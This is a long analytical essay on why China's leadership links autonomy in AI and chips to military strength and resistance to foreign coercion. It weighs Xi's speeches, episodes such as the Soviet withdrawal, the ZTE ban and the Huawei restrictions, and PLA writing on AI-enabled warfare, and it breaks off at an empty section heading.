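# Why Beijing links technological autonomy to military power and resistance to foreign pressure

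## What exactly does Beijing claim?

Self-reliance (自立自强) is the Chinese leadership's name for its policy of making important technologies at home, so that no foreign government can stop China by withholding something it needs. In artificial intelligence (AI), the policy covers models, the chips that run them, and the machines that make the chips. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the commission that commands China's armed forces, gave a reason for the policy in a speech to members of China's national academies of science and engineering on 28 May 2018. The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published part of the speech almost three years later. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, translated that part into English as Xi's *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021).

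Xi told the academicians that China had learned from experience that nobody gets core technologies (关键核心技术) by asking, buying or begging. These are the technologies on which many industries or weapons depend. He said China could "fundamentally guarantee national economic security, national defense security, and other securities" only by holding them in its own hands. Others still controlled the core technologies China relied on, he said, and he counted high-end chips, machine tools, basic software and basic algorithms among the bottlenecks. The month before, the United States had barred its companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer.

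By saying "only", Xi makes control a necessary condition of security, but a country could have that control and still be insecure for other reasons. Most of the published text concerns economic growth, research funding and talent, and Xi did not explain how control would contribute to security, such as how a Chinese-made chip would make a Chinese navy harder to beat. Testing the claim requires filling in the missing steps, which reveals two separate arguments that Xi's sentence combines.

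### The military argument and the leverage argument

Both arguments depend on the idea of technological autonomy, the degree to which a country can make and improve a technology without inputs that a foreign government can withhold.

The military argument runs like this:

1. AI will matter in war.
2. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, draws on civilian technology.
3. Foreign governments may cut off the supply of that technology, or compromise it before it arrives.
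4. So control of the technology at home makes the PLA stronger.

The leverage argument is about coercion, and would hold even if no one ever fought a war:

1. A government can exploit another country's dependence by threatening to withhold what that country needs.
2. Autonomy removes the thing it would withhold.
3. So autonomy gives China freedom of action.

Xi has endorsed most of these premises in his own words. On AI in war, he told a Politburo session on defence on 30 July 2026 to expand the military use of unmanned and intelligent technologies and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Xinhua's fuller Chinese account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026), adds a demand for close, orderly cooperation between the armed forces and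 civilian authorities. Xi had already called for the PLA to draw on civilian technology in the 2018 speech, when he asked officials to speed up military-civil fusion, the policy of moving technology, people and money between civilian industry and the military, and to remove whatever kept civilian firms out of defence work. He returned to the danger of supply cut-offs in a 2020 speech.

The military argument, however, holds only if the Chinese substitute is good enough. If Chinese chips are much worse than the foreign ones they replace, the PLA gives up performance in exchange for certainty of supply. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely a cut-off is and how long a war would last. The leverage argument's conclusion is also too strong, because autonomy in chips protects China only from the threat to withhold chips. A foreign government could still close its markets to Chinese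 goods or shut Chinese banks out of its financial system.

Military power and resistance to foreign pressure don't always go together, so evidence that technological autonomy brings one is only weak evidence that it brings the other. An army that had stockpiled foreign chips would be stronger but no more autonomous. A country whose own chips were slow but plentiful could withstand an embargo and still field mediocre weapons.

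American analyst Gregory Allen argued in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Center for a New American Security, 2019) that when Chinese companies do well in AI and chips, the United States government loses some of its power to press China diplomatically and economically, while the Chinese military and intelligence services gain technology they can use. Sales bring in money and talent and allow large-scale production, which help China withstand the loss of foreign markets and support weapons development. The companies have little room to refuse to help the state, since Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law lets it compel them.

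Allen contrasted this with the Soviet Union, which gave military uses priority for the chipmaking equipment it imported illegally. He argued that Soviet industry never reached a competitive scale and so stayed dependent on Western technology. In his view, China's leaders had drawn the opposite conclusion, that the security services will benefit more in the long run if China builds companies that can win in the market.

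Allen, an American, based this reading on four trips to China in the second half of 2018. He met foreign ministry officials, heads of military AI research, think-tank scholars and company executives, some of them on condition of anonymity. He warned that any generalisation about so large a leadership was "inherently presumptuous". The passage on commercial success is also his own judgement, and he does not quote a Chinese official making the argument.

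Commercial success also doesn't guarantee autonomy, as one of Allen's own examples shows. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, held 74 percent of the world market for consumer drones, yet American components, mostly chips, made up about 35 percent of the cost of the parts in each drone. A company like that can supply the PLA with useful technology and still leave China open to foreign pressure.

### What the leadership wants for AI

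China's autonomy in AI has to be judged across several layers of industry. At the bottom are chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch and inspect circuits on silicon. Factories use them to make chips, often to another company's design; the Taiwanese firm TSMC is the best known of these manufacturers. Memory chips hold data and feed it to the processors. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series, are processors built for AI work, and large numbers of them together provide compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. Above the chips is software, including frameworks for writing AI programs, such as Google's TensorFlow. The trained models sit at the top. A country can be strong in one layer and depend on foreign suppliers in the layer beneath. In 2018 Huawei had designed one of the only two phone processors that used a 7-nanometre manufacturing process, then the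 most advanced, but as Allen's report for CNAS notes, it needed TSMC to make the chip. A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that a government controlling them can cut a buyer off.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on AI. At such sessions an outside expert lectures, Xi speaks, and Xinhua publishes a summary. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published an English translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In it, Xi acknowledges that China must face its "disparities" and tells officials to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software. He wants AI hardware and software that work together and are "autonomously controllable" (自主可控). An editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the session, explains the first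 half of that phrase as freedom from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. That is close to technological autonomy as defined above, and "interference" covers the fear of compromised equipment as well as of losing supply.

The rest of Xi's list is mostly about economic use. He asked for more computing infrastructure and data sharing, tax policy and government purchasing that favour AI, and AI teaching at every stage of education. He also wanted early warning of AI's risks, which he called unprecedented. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina forum, read the passage on chips and software as a direct response to American policy and to what Beijing probably saw as an existential threat from falling behind. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, focused instead on the emphasis on applications. She read it as a sign that Beijing expects to win the competition by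 using AI across the economy and is less interested in a race to artificial general intelligence. The two readings are compatible, since factories and hospitals that run on AI need a secure supply of chips as much as an army does.

The published summary does not mention the PLA, defence or national security. Xinhua's account of the previous Politburo session on AI, held in October 2018 and translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), barely mentions them either. Xi wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", but the account mentions national security only where he spoke of guarding against AI's risks.

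A summary leaves out most of what Xi said, and the leadership does discuss military AI, as it did at the defence session of July 2026. But it often treats defence and technological self-reliance separately. On 8 July 2026 Xi spoke to the academies again. The full text, *在国家科学技术奖励大会、两院院士大会、中国科协第十一次全国代表大会上的讲话* (2026), lists AI and integrated circuits among the priorities and calls for faster progress on self-reliance, but does not mention defence. Xinhua's report on the defence session three weeks later covers Xi's remarks on unmanned systems and combat readiness, but does not mention chips or self-reliance. China's current five-year plan also puts the two subjects in separate parts, as the table of contents in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* shows.

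Among these texts, Xi explicitly ties control of core technology to defence only in the 2018 speech. The plan comes closest after that. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the United States Congress, describes the plan as providing for a "green channel" to carry scientific advances into military use, and for standards and infrastructure that civilian and defence users can share. Xi has stated the parts of the military argument many times but has seldom connected them in public. The leverage argument is more explicit, because Beijing's stated reason for the policy is that others control what China needs.

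### Autonomy, autarky and leadership

Xi rejected autarky, or closing off trade and living on what a country makes itself, in the same 2018 speech in which he demanded control over technology. He told the academicians that independent innovation takes place "in an open environment" and that China could "absolutely not go forward with closed doors". He wanted Chinese scientists to join international projects, start new ones and make the most of the world's research. He again paired the two demands in his *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference, National Science and Technology Awards Conference* (2024), saying that China must keep the "lifeline" of science and technology in its own hands and also continue open cooperation.

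By 2026 Beijing's calls for openness had become more pointed. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, published as *Full text* (2026), Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and urged governments to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. He named nobody, but the remark fits American export controls, which forbid or require a licence for the sale of listed goods, such as advanced chips, to China.

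CRS describes the market openings in the new plan as selective and controlled, and says that China uses foreign business and research ties to fill gaps in its own abilities. Allen similarly concluded in 2019 that China's leaders wanted to keep access to foreign technology in the short term and become independent of it in the long term. A foreign chipmaker might reasonably suspect that it will keep its access to the Chinese market only until a Chinese rival is ready. That is a real grievance, but the policy is not autarky, because an autonomous China would still buy from abroad wherever that suited it, and could stop, or be cut off, without serious harm.

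Beijing also wants leadership, which means being first. In 2018 Xi described a path on which China follows, then runs alongside, then leads. By July 2026 he was saying that China was moving quickly from participant and contributor to "pioneer and leader", as reported in China Daily's *Xi calls for advancing sci-tech innovation* (2026). A country can have either leadership or autonomy without the other. Nvidia, an American company, led the world in AI chips while TSMC made them in Taiwan, and a country could build every layer of AI itself and still be years behind. Press coverage tends to combine the two aims. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026), for example, lists technological dominance and insulation from American export controls as aims of the same plan.

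For the leverage argument, second-best chips are sufficient if China can make enough of them. The military argument requires more, because the PLA's equipment has to be good enough against the best-armed opponent it might face. Neither argument requires China to be first. The ambition to lead goes further, and so does another aim that CRS finds in the five-year plan, to bring global supply chains under Chinese control. That control would make other countries depend on China, much as Xi complained in 2018 that China depended on them.

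## Which experiences led China's leaders to this view?

Chinese officials and state newspapers explain the drive for self-reliance largely by citing times when a foreign government cut off China's access to technology or expertise. Their examples run from 1960, when the Soviet Union called its experts home, to 2019, when the United States restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei. Most of these episodes are well documented, but their effects are harder to establish because in several cases China had begun work on its own version of the technology before the foreign supply stopped.

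### The Soviet withdrawal of 1960

In 1954 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to help China develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, argues that he wanted Mao Zedong's support in a power struggle in Moscow. Mao intended from the start to use the help for weapons. He backed Khrushchev again during a second leadership crisis in 1957, and Soviet aid then expanded to uranium enrichment, plutonium reprocessing, warhead design and missiles.

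Relations with Moscow soured in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the government in Taiwan, without consulting the Soviets. In June 1959 the Soviet Union broke a promise to send China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had left. Civilian projects lost their Soviet experts too. In December 1963 the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, reported that Moscow had recalled 1,390 experts and cancelled 343 contracts and 257 joint scientific and technical projects. Taiwan Today carried the tally in English. In his *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party* (1960), Khrushchev gave East Germany's rulers a similar figure of about 1,500 Soviet specialists in China.

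China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The project's code name, 596, stood for June 1959, the month the Soviet Union broke its promise to help China build the bomb. A Chinese rocket put the country's first satellite into orbit in April 1970. Chinese officials still cite the weapons and space programmes of those years, known together as "two bombs, one satellite", as proof of what the country can do alone.

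The archives support a narrower lesson, that a country can finish a weapon alone once it has absorbed enough foreign knowledge. Shen and Xia conclude that Soviet assistance had already helped China establish a comprehensive nuclear industry, and that the cut-off came far too late to stop the programme. It did cause delays, because some projects lacked equipment or finished designs, and it may have hardened Mao's resolve. China also drew on scientists trained in the West. Qian Sanqiang, sometimes called the father of the Chinese bomb, had studied in Paris for more than a decade, according to the Nuclear Museum. The episode is a weaker guide to chips, because a state can spend almost any amount on a few bombs, while a chip industry has to make huge numbers of working parts at prices customers can afford.

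### Arms and satellite navigation

After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States suspended arms sales to China and the European Community declared an arms embargo. The American manufacturer Grumman had been fitting new electronics to China's J-8 fighter. Washington suspended the work, and China cancelled the contract the following year.

China first responded to the embargo by finding another supplier. It bought Su-27 fighters from Moscow, receiving the first in 1992, and for years put Russian engines into fighters of its own design. The embargo gave China a reason to distrust Western suppliers, but the Russian purchases showed that a buyer with money can sometimes get around a cut-off without becoming autonomous. That option depended on Russia's need for cash and willingness to sell.

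Satellite navigation is a less certain case. Chinese writers often trace BeiDou, China's counterpart to the American Global Positioning System (GPS), to two humiliations. The first came in 1993, when the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. Chinese retellings add that the Americans cut off the ship's GPS signal. The second came in March 1996, when the PLA fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and, according to these accounts, lost track of two of them because the United States had interfered with GPS.

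The inspection of the *Yinhe* is well documented, but the 1996 story rests largely on a retired PLA officer's recollection, published in a Hong Kong newspaper more than a decade later. Other explanations are possible. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal worldwide, so a missile that relied on it would have been inaccurate even without special interference. The 1996 incident also cannot have been the origin of BeiDou, because China had approved the project in 1994. China launched the first BeiDou satellites in 2000, and the system reached global coverage in 2020. Between those dates, China joined Europe's Galileo navigation project as a partner, which suggests that it had not yet given up on sharing a system.

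Even so, the underlying fear was reasonable. The American military ran GPS and could degrade it, so if the PLA had depended on GPS, it would have relied on its most likely opponent to guide its missiles.

### Snowden and the supercomputers

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service. The documents described how American technology companies helped their government spy on foreigners. The disclosures raised the fear that imported equipment and software might be used to spy on China, a different danger from having technology withheld.

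*Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) collects Chinese reactions from newspapers and policy documents. The *Study Times*, which the party's training school publishes for officials, wrote that China could not "always be tenants in cyberspace". A procurement newspaper under the finance ministry urged the state to encourage domestic network and software companies. Xi cited American surveillance programmes in a speech in August 2013. The following February the party set up a leading group on network security, chaired by Xi, to settle disputes among the many agencies responsible for it. In 2016 the legislature passed a network security law that provided for national security reviews. A national strategy published that year stated that China's core technologies and equipment left it "subject to the control of others".

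In 2015 the United States added three Chinese supercomputing centres and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The decision stopped Intel from selling chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. American officials said they believed the supercomputers contributed to work on nuclear explosives.

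The next year China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors and took first place in the world rankings. Chinese engineers had already built a Sunway supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors by 2011, so the ban can at most have sped up work that was well under way.

### ZTE

ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, and the Chinese state owned part of it. For years it violated the American embargo on Iran by supplying the country with networks containing American equipment, and it shipped equipment illegally to North Korea. The fullest account of its conduct is the *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, which imposed the 2018 ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the U.S. Department of Commerce that enforces export controls, issued the order.

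ZTE's legal department drafted a memorandum in 2011 on how to evade American export controls, and the chief executive approved it. In early 2016, while American investigators were examining the company, ZTE formed a team of employees to destroy or alter records of its business in Iran. Each member had to sign a secrecy agreement with a penalty of one million yuan, about $150,000. ZTE also misled its outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed false statements to the American government.

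In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which $300 million was suspended. The settlement also included a seven-year ban on dealing in American goods and technology, suspended as long as the company kept to the terms.

ZTE broke the terms of its settlement within months. It had told the American government that it had punished, or would punish, 39 employees and officials for their part in the scheme. When the bureau asked for evidence in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of the 39 had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE admitted the false statements but asked why it would knowingly risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" over a few letters and bonuses. The bureau dismissed the question as a red herring and activated the ban on 15 April.

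ZTE had exaggerated the threat only slightly. American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in its products, including Qualcomm chips for its phones, according to the legal news site JD Supra. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, the company told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its major operating activities had ceased. It was not yet bankrupt and still had the money to buy parts, but it could no longer get the ones it needed.

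Four days later President Donald Trump announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, and complained that too many people in China had lost their jobs. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) noted that he acted against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials. The two sides reached a deal in June, and the ban ended on 13 July. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow, and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. It also accepted a compliance team chosen by the department for a ten-year term, during which the department could impose a new ban if ZTE committed further violations.

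As far as the record shows, the United States did not impose the ban to change Chinese policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) describes it as a regulatory action unrelated to trade disputes. The facts support that description, since ZTE had committed the offence, admitted it and agreed in advance to the punishment. Trump's intervention made the separation from trade disputes less clear. If a president could restore a company's supplies as part of his dealings with Xi, Beijing had reason to think that he or a successor could also cut them off to gain concessions. Whatever its motive, the ban had also revealed how dependent ZTE was on those supplies.

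### The lessons Beijing drew

Later in 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which handles legislation between the parliament's annual sessions. DigiChina published the lecture in English as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018). Tan called the ZTE ban a "disaster" that China must not repeat, and argued that it showed the importance of "independent, controllable" technology in core electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and foundational software. He didn't mention Iran or the false statements in drawing this lesson.

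He then applied it to AI. He told the legislators that American companies already led in AI chips, servers, operating systems and cloud services, and that no Chinese company appeared in the top ten of a recent ranking of more than 100 AI chip firms. He warned of a "hollowing out", by which he seems to have meant an AI industry with many applications that depended on other countries for the underlying technology. His remedies included efficient AI chips, platforms for machine learning, basic research and closer civil-military integration.

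But ZTE was only part of one of his eight recommendations. He also warned of an AI bubble, asked for better laws, and wanted China to share low-cost AI platforms with poorer countries. The lecture is good evidence that the ban had become a standard argument for autonomy by late 2018, but much weaker evidence that the ban was the main reason China was investing in AI.

From April to July 2018 the *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper under China's science ministry, published articles on 35 technologies that a foreign government might withhold next. China had to import them because it could not make them well enough or in large enough quantities. CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) is a translation of the education ministry's summary of the series. The first article concerned lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The best Chinese machine on show could print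 features of 90 nanometres, while foreign ones had reached a dozen or so. The second article, on chips, named ZTE in its headline. Others covered operating systems and chip-design software, a market in which three foreign companies earned 70 percent of worldwide revenue. By Defense One's count (2024), eight of the 35 technologies were for designing and making advanced chips.

The rest of the list shows that Chinese industry depended on much more than American electronics. It includes steel for aircraft landing gear, cutters for maintaining railway tracks, and Japanese machines for making phone screens. One article, drawing on press reports, described how a five-millimetre error in foreign-made landing-gear parts had delayed the first flight of the J-10 fighter by eight or nine months.

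The newspaper also blamed problems within China. In its analysis of the series, CSET found that many Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones. Chinese universities made breakthroughs that never reached the market. These problems existed before any embargo, and they help explain why the list was so long despite years of official support for domestic suppliers.

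The measures against Huawei, a bigger company than ZTE, made the danger look less isolated. Canadian police arrested its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 the United States extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, which cut the company off from TSMC, its main chip manufacturer. Neither the chips nor the factory were American, so the cutoff showed how far down the supply chain a chokepoint could lie. China responded partly through legislation. Tan and colleagues count a new export control law, two counter-sanctions regulations and a counter-sanctions law in 2020 and 2021. These gave Beijing formal means of counter-leverage, the power to answer a threat by withholding something the other side needs.

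The government also asked scholars for advice. In April 2019, a few weeks before Huawei's listing, the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited applications for an emergency study of how to overcome chokepoints. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha 2023) describes how six lead scholars managed dozens of researchers for a year on one general project and five narrower ones, including one on military-civil fusion. The budgets were small, with 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) for the general project, led by Chen Jin of Tsinghua University.

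Chen and a co-author concluded that China's system for organising research could not solve the problem and needed a higher-level body to direct it. The party created a Central Commission for Science and Technology in 2023. Another project leader, Zhang Zhihe, studied chips in consultation with Chinese manufacturers, and one of his team's reports reached Liu He, the vice premier in charge of the economy. In one paper, Zhang and his colleagues compared China with Japan, which they believed had given in to American trade pressure in the late twentieth century and then stagnated. Laha writes that the government was probably already considering many of the scholars' ideas, and that the research gave those ideas extra support.

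### Did foreign pressure create the policy?

The best evidence that American actions changed Chinese policy comes from a study by Tan and colleagues, available through the University of Oxford. They collected 482,220 articles published in official Chinese newspapers between January 2005 and December 2021 whose titles contained the Chinese for "innovation", "science and technology" or "technology". They then measured how common two groups of terms were each month. The security terms were "information security", "network security" and "data sovereignty". The terms for what the researchers call decoupling were "chokepoint", "self-reliance", "indigenous research" and "technological independence and strengthening".

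The security terms became much more common after Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013 and remained more common than before. Use of the decoupling terms began to rise in April 2018, the month of the ZTE ban. From that year, use of "international cooperation" and "external liberalization", the researchers' markers of openness, levelled off and then declined. Before 2018, only security-focused newspapers had shown much interest in decoupling, and only occasionally. Afterwards, general, economic and technical newspapers also took it up.

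To check that this was more than talk, the researchers counted documents from the party leadership, the legislature and the cabinet. Mentions of "network security" rose after Snowden's leaks, and mentions of "chokepoint" and the "whole-of-nation system", meaning state-coordinated innovation, rose from 2018. The researchers also considered whether Xi's arrival could explain the change. He took over the party in late 2012, but newspaper coverage did not change at once. In March 2013 he was still urging scientists to use international resources, and he began to speak regularly about network security only after the leaks. Slow changes in culture or the balance of power don't explain such sudden jumps either.

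This timing strongly suggests that the American actions made a difference. But the state controls these newspapers, so they show what the authorities wanted officials and the public to hear, which may differ from what persuaded the leaders. The ZTE case may have prompted a new policy or helped the leaders justify an existing one. The trade war also began in 2018, and the monthly counts can't fully separate its effect from that of the technology bans.

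The count of decoupling terms may have missed an older wish for home-made technology, because it leaves out "indigenous innovation", the slogan of Chinese science policy in the 2000s. But the researchers interpret indigenous innovation in that period as relying on foreign investment and cooperation, and think planners saw foreign technology mainly as a way to catch up.

China's main science plan of the period supports only part of that answer. The government issued it in 2006, twelve years before the ZTE ban, to run until 2020. The plan stated that China could not buy true core technologies in fields vital to its economy and national security, and Xi told the academicians much the same in 2018. It aimed to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology to 30 percent or less. The first of its sixteen major projects covered core electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and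 basic software. Tan Tieniu repeated that project's title almost word for word when he named the technologies that the ZTE ban had shown to be vital.

Made in China 2025, the government's May 2015 industrial plan, also came before the ZTE ban. According to Allen's report for CNAS, it aimed for Chinese chip production equal to 80 percent of domestic consumption by 2030. Allen also cites a Tsinghua University study which found that no other policy had done more to shape regional governments' plans for AI. Much of the state was therefore already working towards autonomy when ZTE ran out of parts. This suggests that the ZTE ban did not start the policy, but an earlier American shock may have strengthened it, since the plan came two years after Snowden's disclosures.

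The 2006 programme is the better evidence of a long-standing aim because it predates both shocks in the newspaper study. But a plan shows what a government wanted and is weak evidence of how much it would give up to get it. Twelve years later, the *Science and Technology Daily* found China still dependent on imports for high-end chips and basic software. Officials may not have pushed hard enough while imports were easy to get, or the technology may simply have been difficult. The programme's early date also doesn't prove that foreign pressure was irrelevant, since its drafters knew about the Soviet withdrawal and the arms embargo.

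Most of this evidence fits the view that events since 2013 gave an older goal higher priority. China's government had long wanted its own core technologies, but officials disagreed about the risk of relying on foreigners in the meantime. According to Tan and colleagues, the PLA and the main economic planning agency were more wary of this reliance, while the commerce and foreign ministries favored openness. The Snowden, ZTE and Huawei cases gave the warier side examples that were hard to dispute. Allen made a similar point in 2019, writing that independence had long been China's goal but had "taken on new urgency".

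If that is right, lifting American restrictions would probably not end the policy. Chinese companies might well return to the foreign chips they preferred, but the government would still have its older reasons for paying for domestic ones, as well as the recent memory of what happened to ZTE.

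## How is control of AI supposed to strengthen the military?

Beijing's military case for self-reliance depends on the claim that AI under Chinese control strengthens the PLA more than imported AI would. Showing that AI strengthens the PLA isn't enough, because armies can buy technology as well as make it. American forces, for example, gained a new ability while relying on foreign manufacturing. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, an essay by Gregory Allen for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to speed up its use of AI and found that its existing computers couldn't handle the work. Maven bought large numbers of Nvidia processors, and Nvidia relied on TSMC in Taiwan, an island China claims, to make its best chips.

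The PLA might still benefit from using domestic technology instead of imports, because supplies would continue during a long war or blockade and no foreign supplier could have tampered with them. A large domestic AI industry would also provide cheap equipment, engineers and models. The most ambitious hope is that China will overtake the United States by adopting military AI sooner. The value of these advantages depends on what the PLA expects AI to do.

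### Intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's term for a stage of war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), presented to a commission that advises Congress, describes two earlier stages. Mechanization supplies modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization links them through networks. In 2020 Beijing decided to pursue all three stages at once, with 2027 as a target date. *Intrinsic logic of integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization* (Wang, 2024), from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, argues that each stage produces the technology that later overcomes its limits, as the mechanized age did with the computer and the information age with AI.

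Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng described the expected change in a *PLA Daily* article, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (2026). In older wars, they write, reports travelled up the chain of command to a commander who had to guess at the overall situation from incomplete information. They expect future commanders to have far too much information. AI would discard most of it, rank the rest and keep the picture of the battle up to date. It could, for example, work out an opponent's habits of command from large amounts of communications data. Soldiers, drones and headquarters would all share the picture, so units could keep fighting after a strike on their command post. The commander would see several plans, with the odds and downsides of each, and pick one that was good enough in the time available.

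PLA writers differ on how much AI should decide. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the *PLA Daily* for articles that give a human commander the final say over AI-enabled operations, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. This keyword search measures how often the newspaper repeats the principle, not whether officers believe it. But Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called in the journal *China Military Science* for algorithms to produce optimal plans and for AI to automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that relayed a Bloomberg report. The two positions are compatible if officers set limits on what a machine can do and can step in, which is how the *PLA Daily* usually presents autonomy.

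Some civilian scholars expect AI to change warfare less. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, published in a Peking University journal in 2020, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong treated AI as a tool for processing data by explicit rules. They thought it would make unmanned weapons cheaper, spread decisions across a network and speed up the cycle of observing and acting, but that the result would still be informatized war, fought with more capable units.

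Any AI that worked well enough would bring these benefits, whoever made it. Some PLA officials do connect military technology to self-reliance. *Military official emphasizes innovation, self-reliance* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Zhang Zhan, the political commissar of the National University of Defense Technology, called for breakthroughs in core technologies that would "fundamentally reverse dependence on others". But it isn't clear from that call how ending dependence would help win a battle.

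### Lessons from Ukraine and Iran

In August 2026 the *PLA Daily* ran a series of commentaries on the war in Ukraine, according to a summary by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group. One writer stressed how quickly battlefield data led to new drone designs. ISW thinks that pace would force the PLA to change how it buys equipment. Another writer called cheap unmanned systems the "spear" of modern conflict. A third urged commanders to find new uses for old weapons, which were still effective in Ukraine.

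The series also predicted that warfare would move beyond the kind of fighting seen in Ukraine. It expected AI-controlled swarms to find and strike targets very quickly. One article predicted that attrition would give way to "dissipative warfare", in which an army uses superior information to stop its enemy from fighting as a coherent whole, and destroying equipment matters less. An October *PLA Daily* article, *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展* (2026), gave an example of the speed expected. Citing unnamed foreign media, it described a Russian Geran-4 drone that had located Ukrainian aircraft on an airfield in June and guided fire onto them within tens of seconds.

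ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that the PLA interprets the war in Ukraine as confirming what it already believed. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both experimented with swarms, but small, cheap drones with human pilots still dominate. The PLA had invested in swarms and large reconnaissance drones before the war, and its writers tend to play down the cheap ones. ISW concedes that the Chinese approach may eventually prove better. However, the U.S. Army War College's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* interprets a March 2026 *PLA Daily* article on winning by numbers with swarms as a possible shift towards cheap, mass-produced weapons. The PLA has also added drone warfare to its yearly training requirements, according to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026).

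The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 gave PLA writers a better example of AI in war. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that a *PLA Daily* commentary called it the first war in which AI had served the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. PLA researchers studying earlier fighting with Iran had also noticed that interceptors were expensive and quickly ran short, according to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026).

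These wars therefore support different parts of Beijing's case. If cheap drones and missiles decide the next war, the PLA needs factories that can replace hundreds of thousands of them, but if AI-run command decides it, it needs good models and the chips to train them.

### Supply in a long war

In a war over Taiwan, the PLA could lose thousands of drones a week, each carrying a processor that recognises targets after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. If China imported those processors, the United States and its allies could stop selling them, or a blockade could stop them from arriving, and drone production would end when the stockpile ran out. Making the processors in Chinese factories would allow production to continue.

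The value of that assurance depends on the length of the war. An army that uses 100,000 processors a month and has stored 600,000 can fight for six months on foreign chips. It would lose nothing by importing in a three-month war, and would gain if the foreign chips were better, but in a two-year war it would have no chips for the last eighteen months. Even mediocre domestic chips would then be far better than none. The Pentagon concluded in December 2025 that the PLA now expects a prolonged fight over Taiwan, according to Army Recognition's *China Adapts Russia-Ukraine War Lessons to Shape Taiwan Invasion Planning*. If the Pentagon is right, the case for domestic supply has become stronger.

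Some goods also get through embargoes. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems in 2022 and found at least 450 foreign-made components. Russia kept building missiles under sanctions, but it bought many of the parts through traders in mainland China and Hong Kong. A blockaded China would have no neighbour as large as itself to help it.

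War uses up drones much faster than it uses up the servers in data centres. A server bought in peacetime keeps working until it fails or is destroyed, so a government that expects its supply to be cut off can stock up beforehand. Assured supply matters most for the parts that war uses up quickly, which are rarely the most advanced.

### Which tasks need the best chips?

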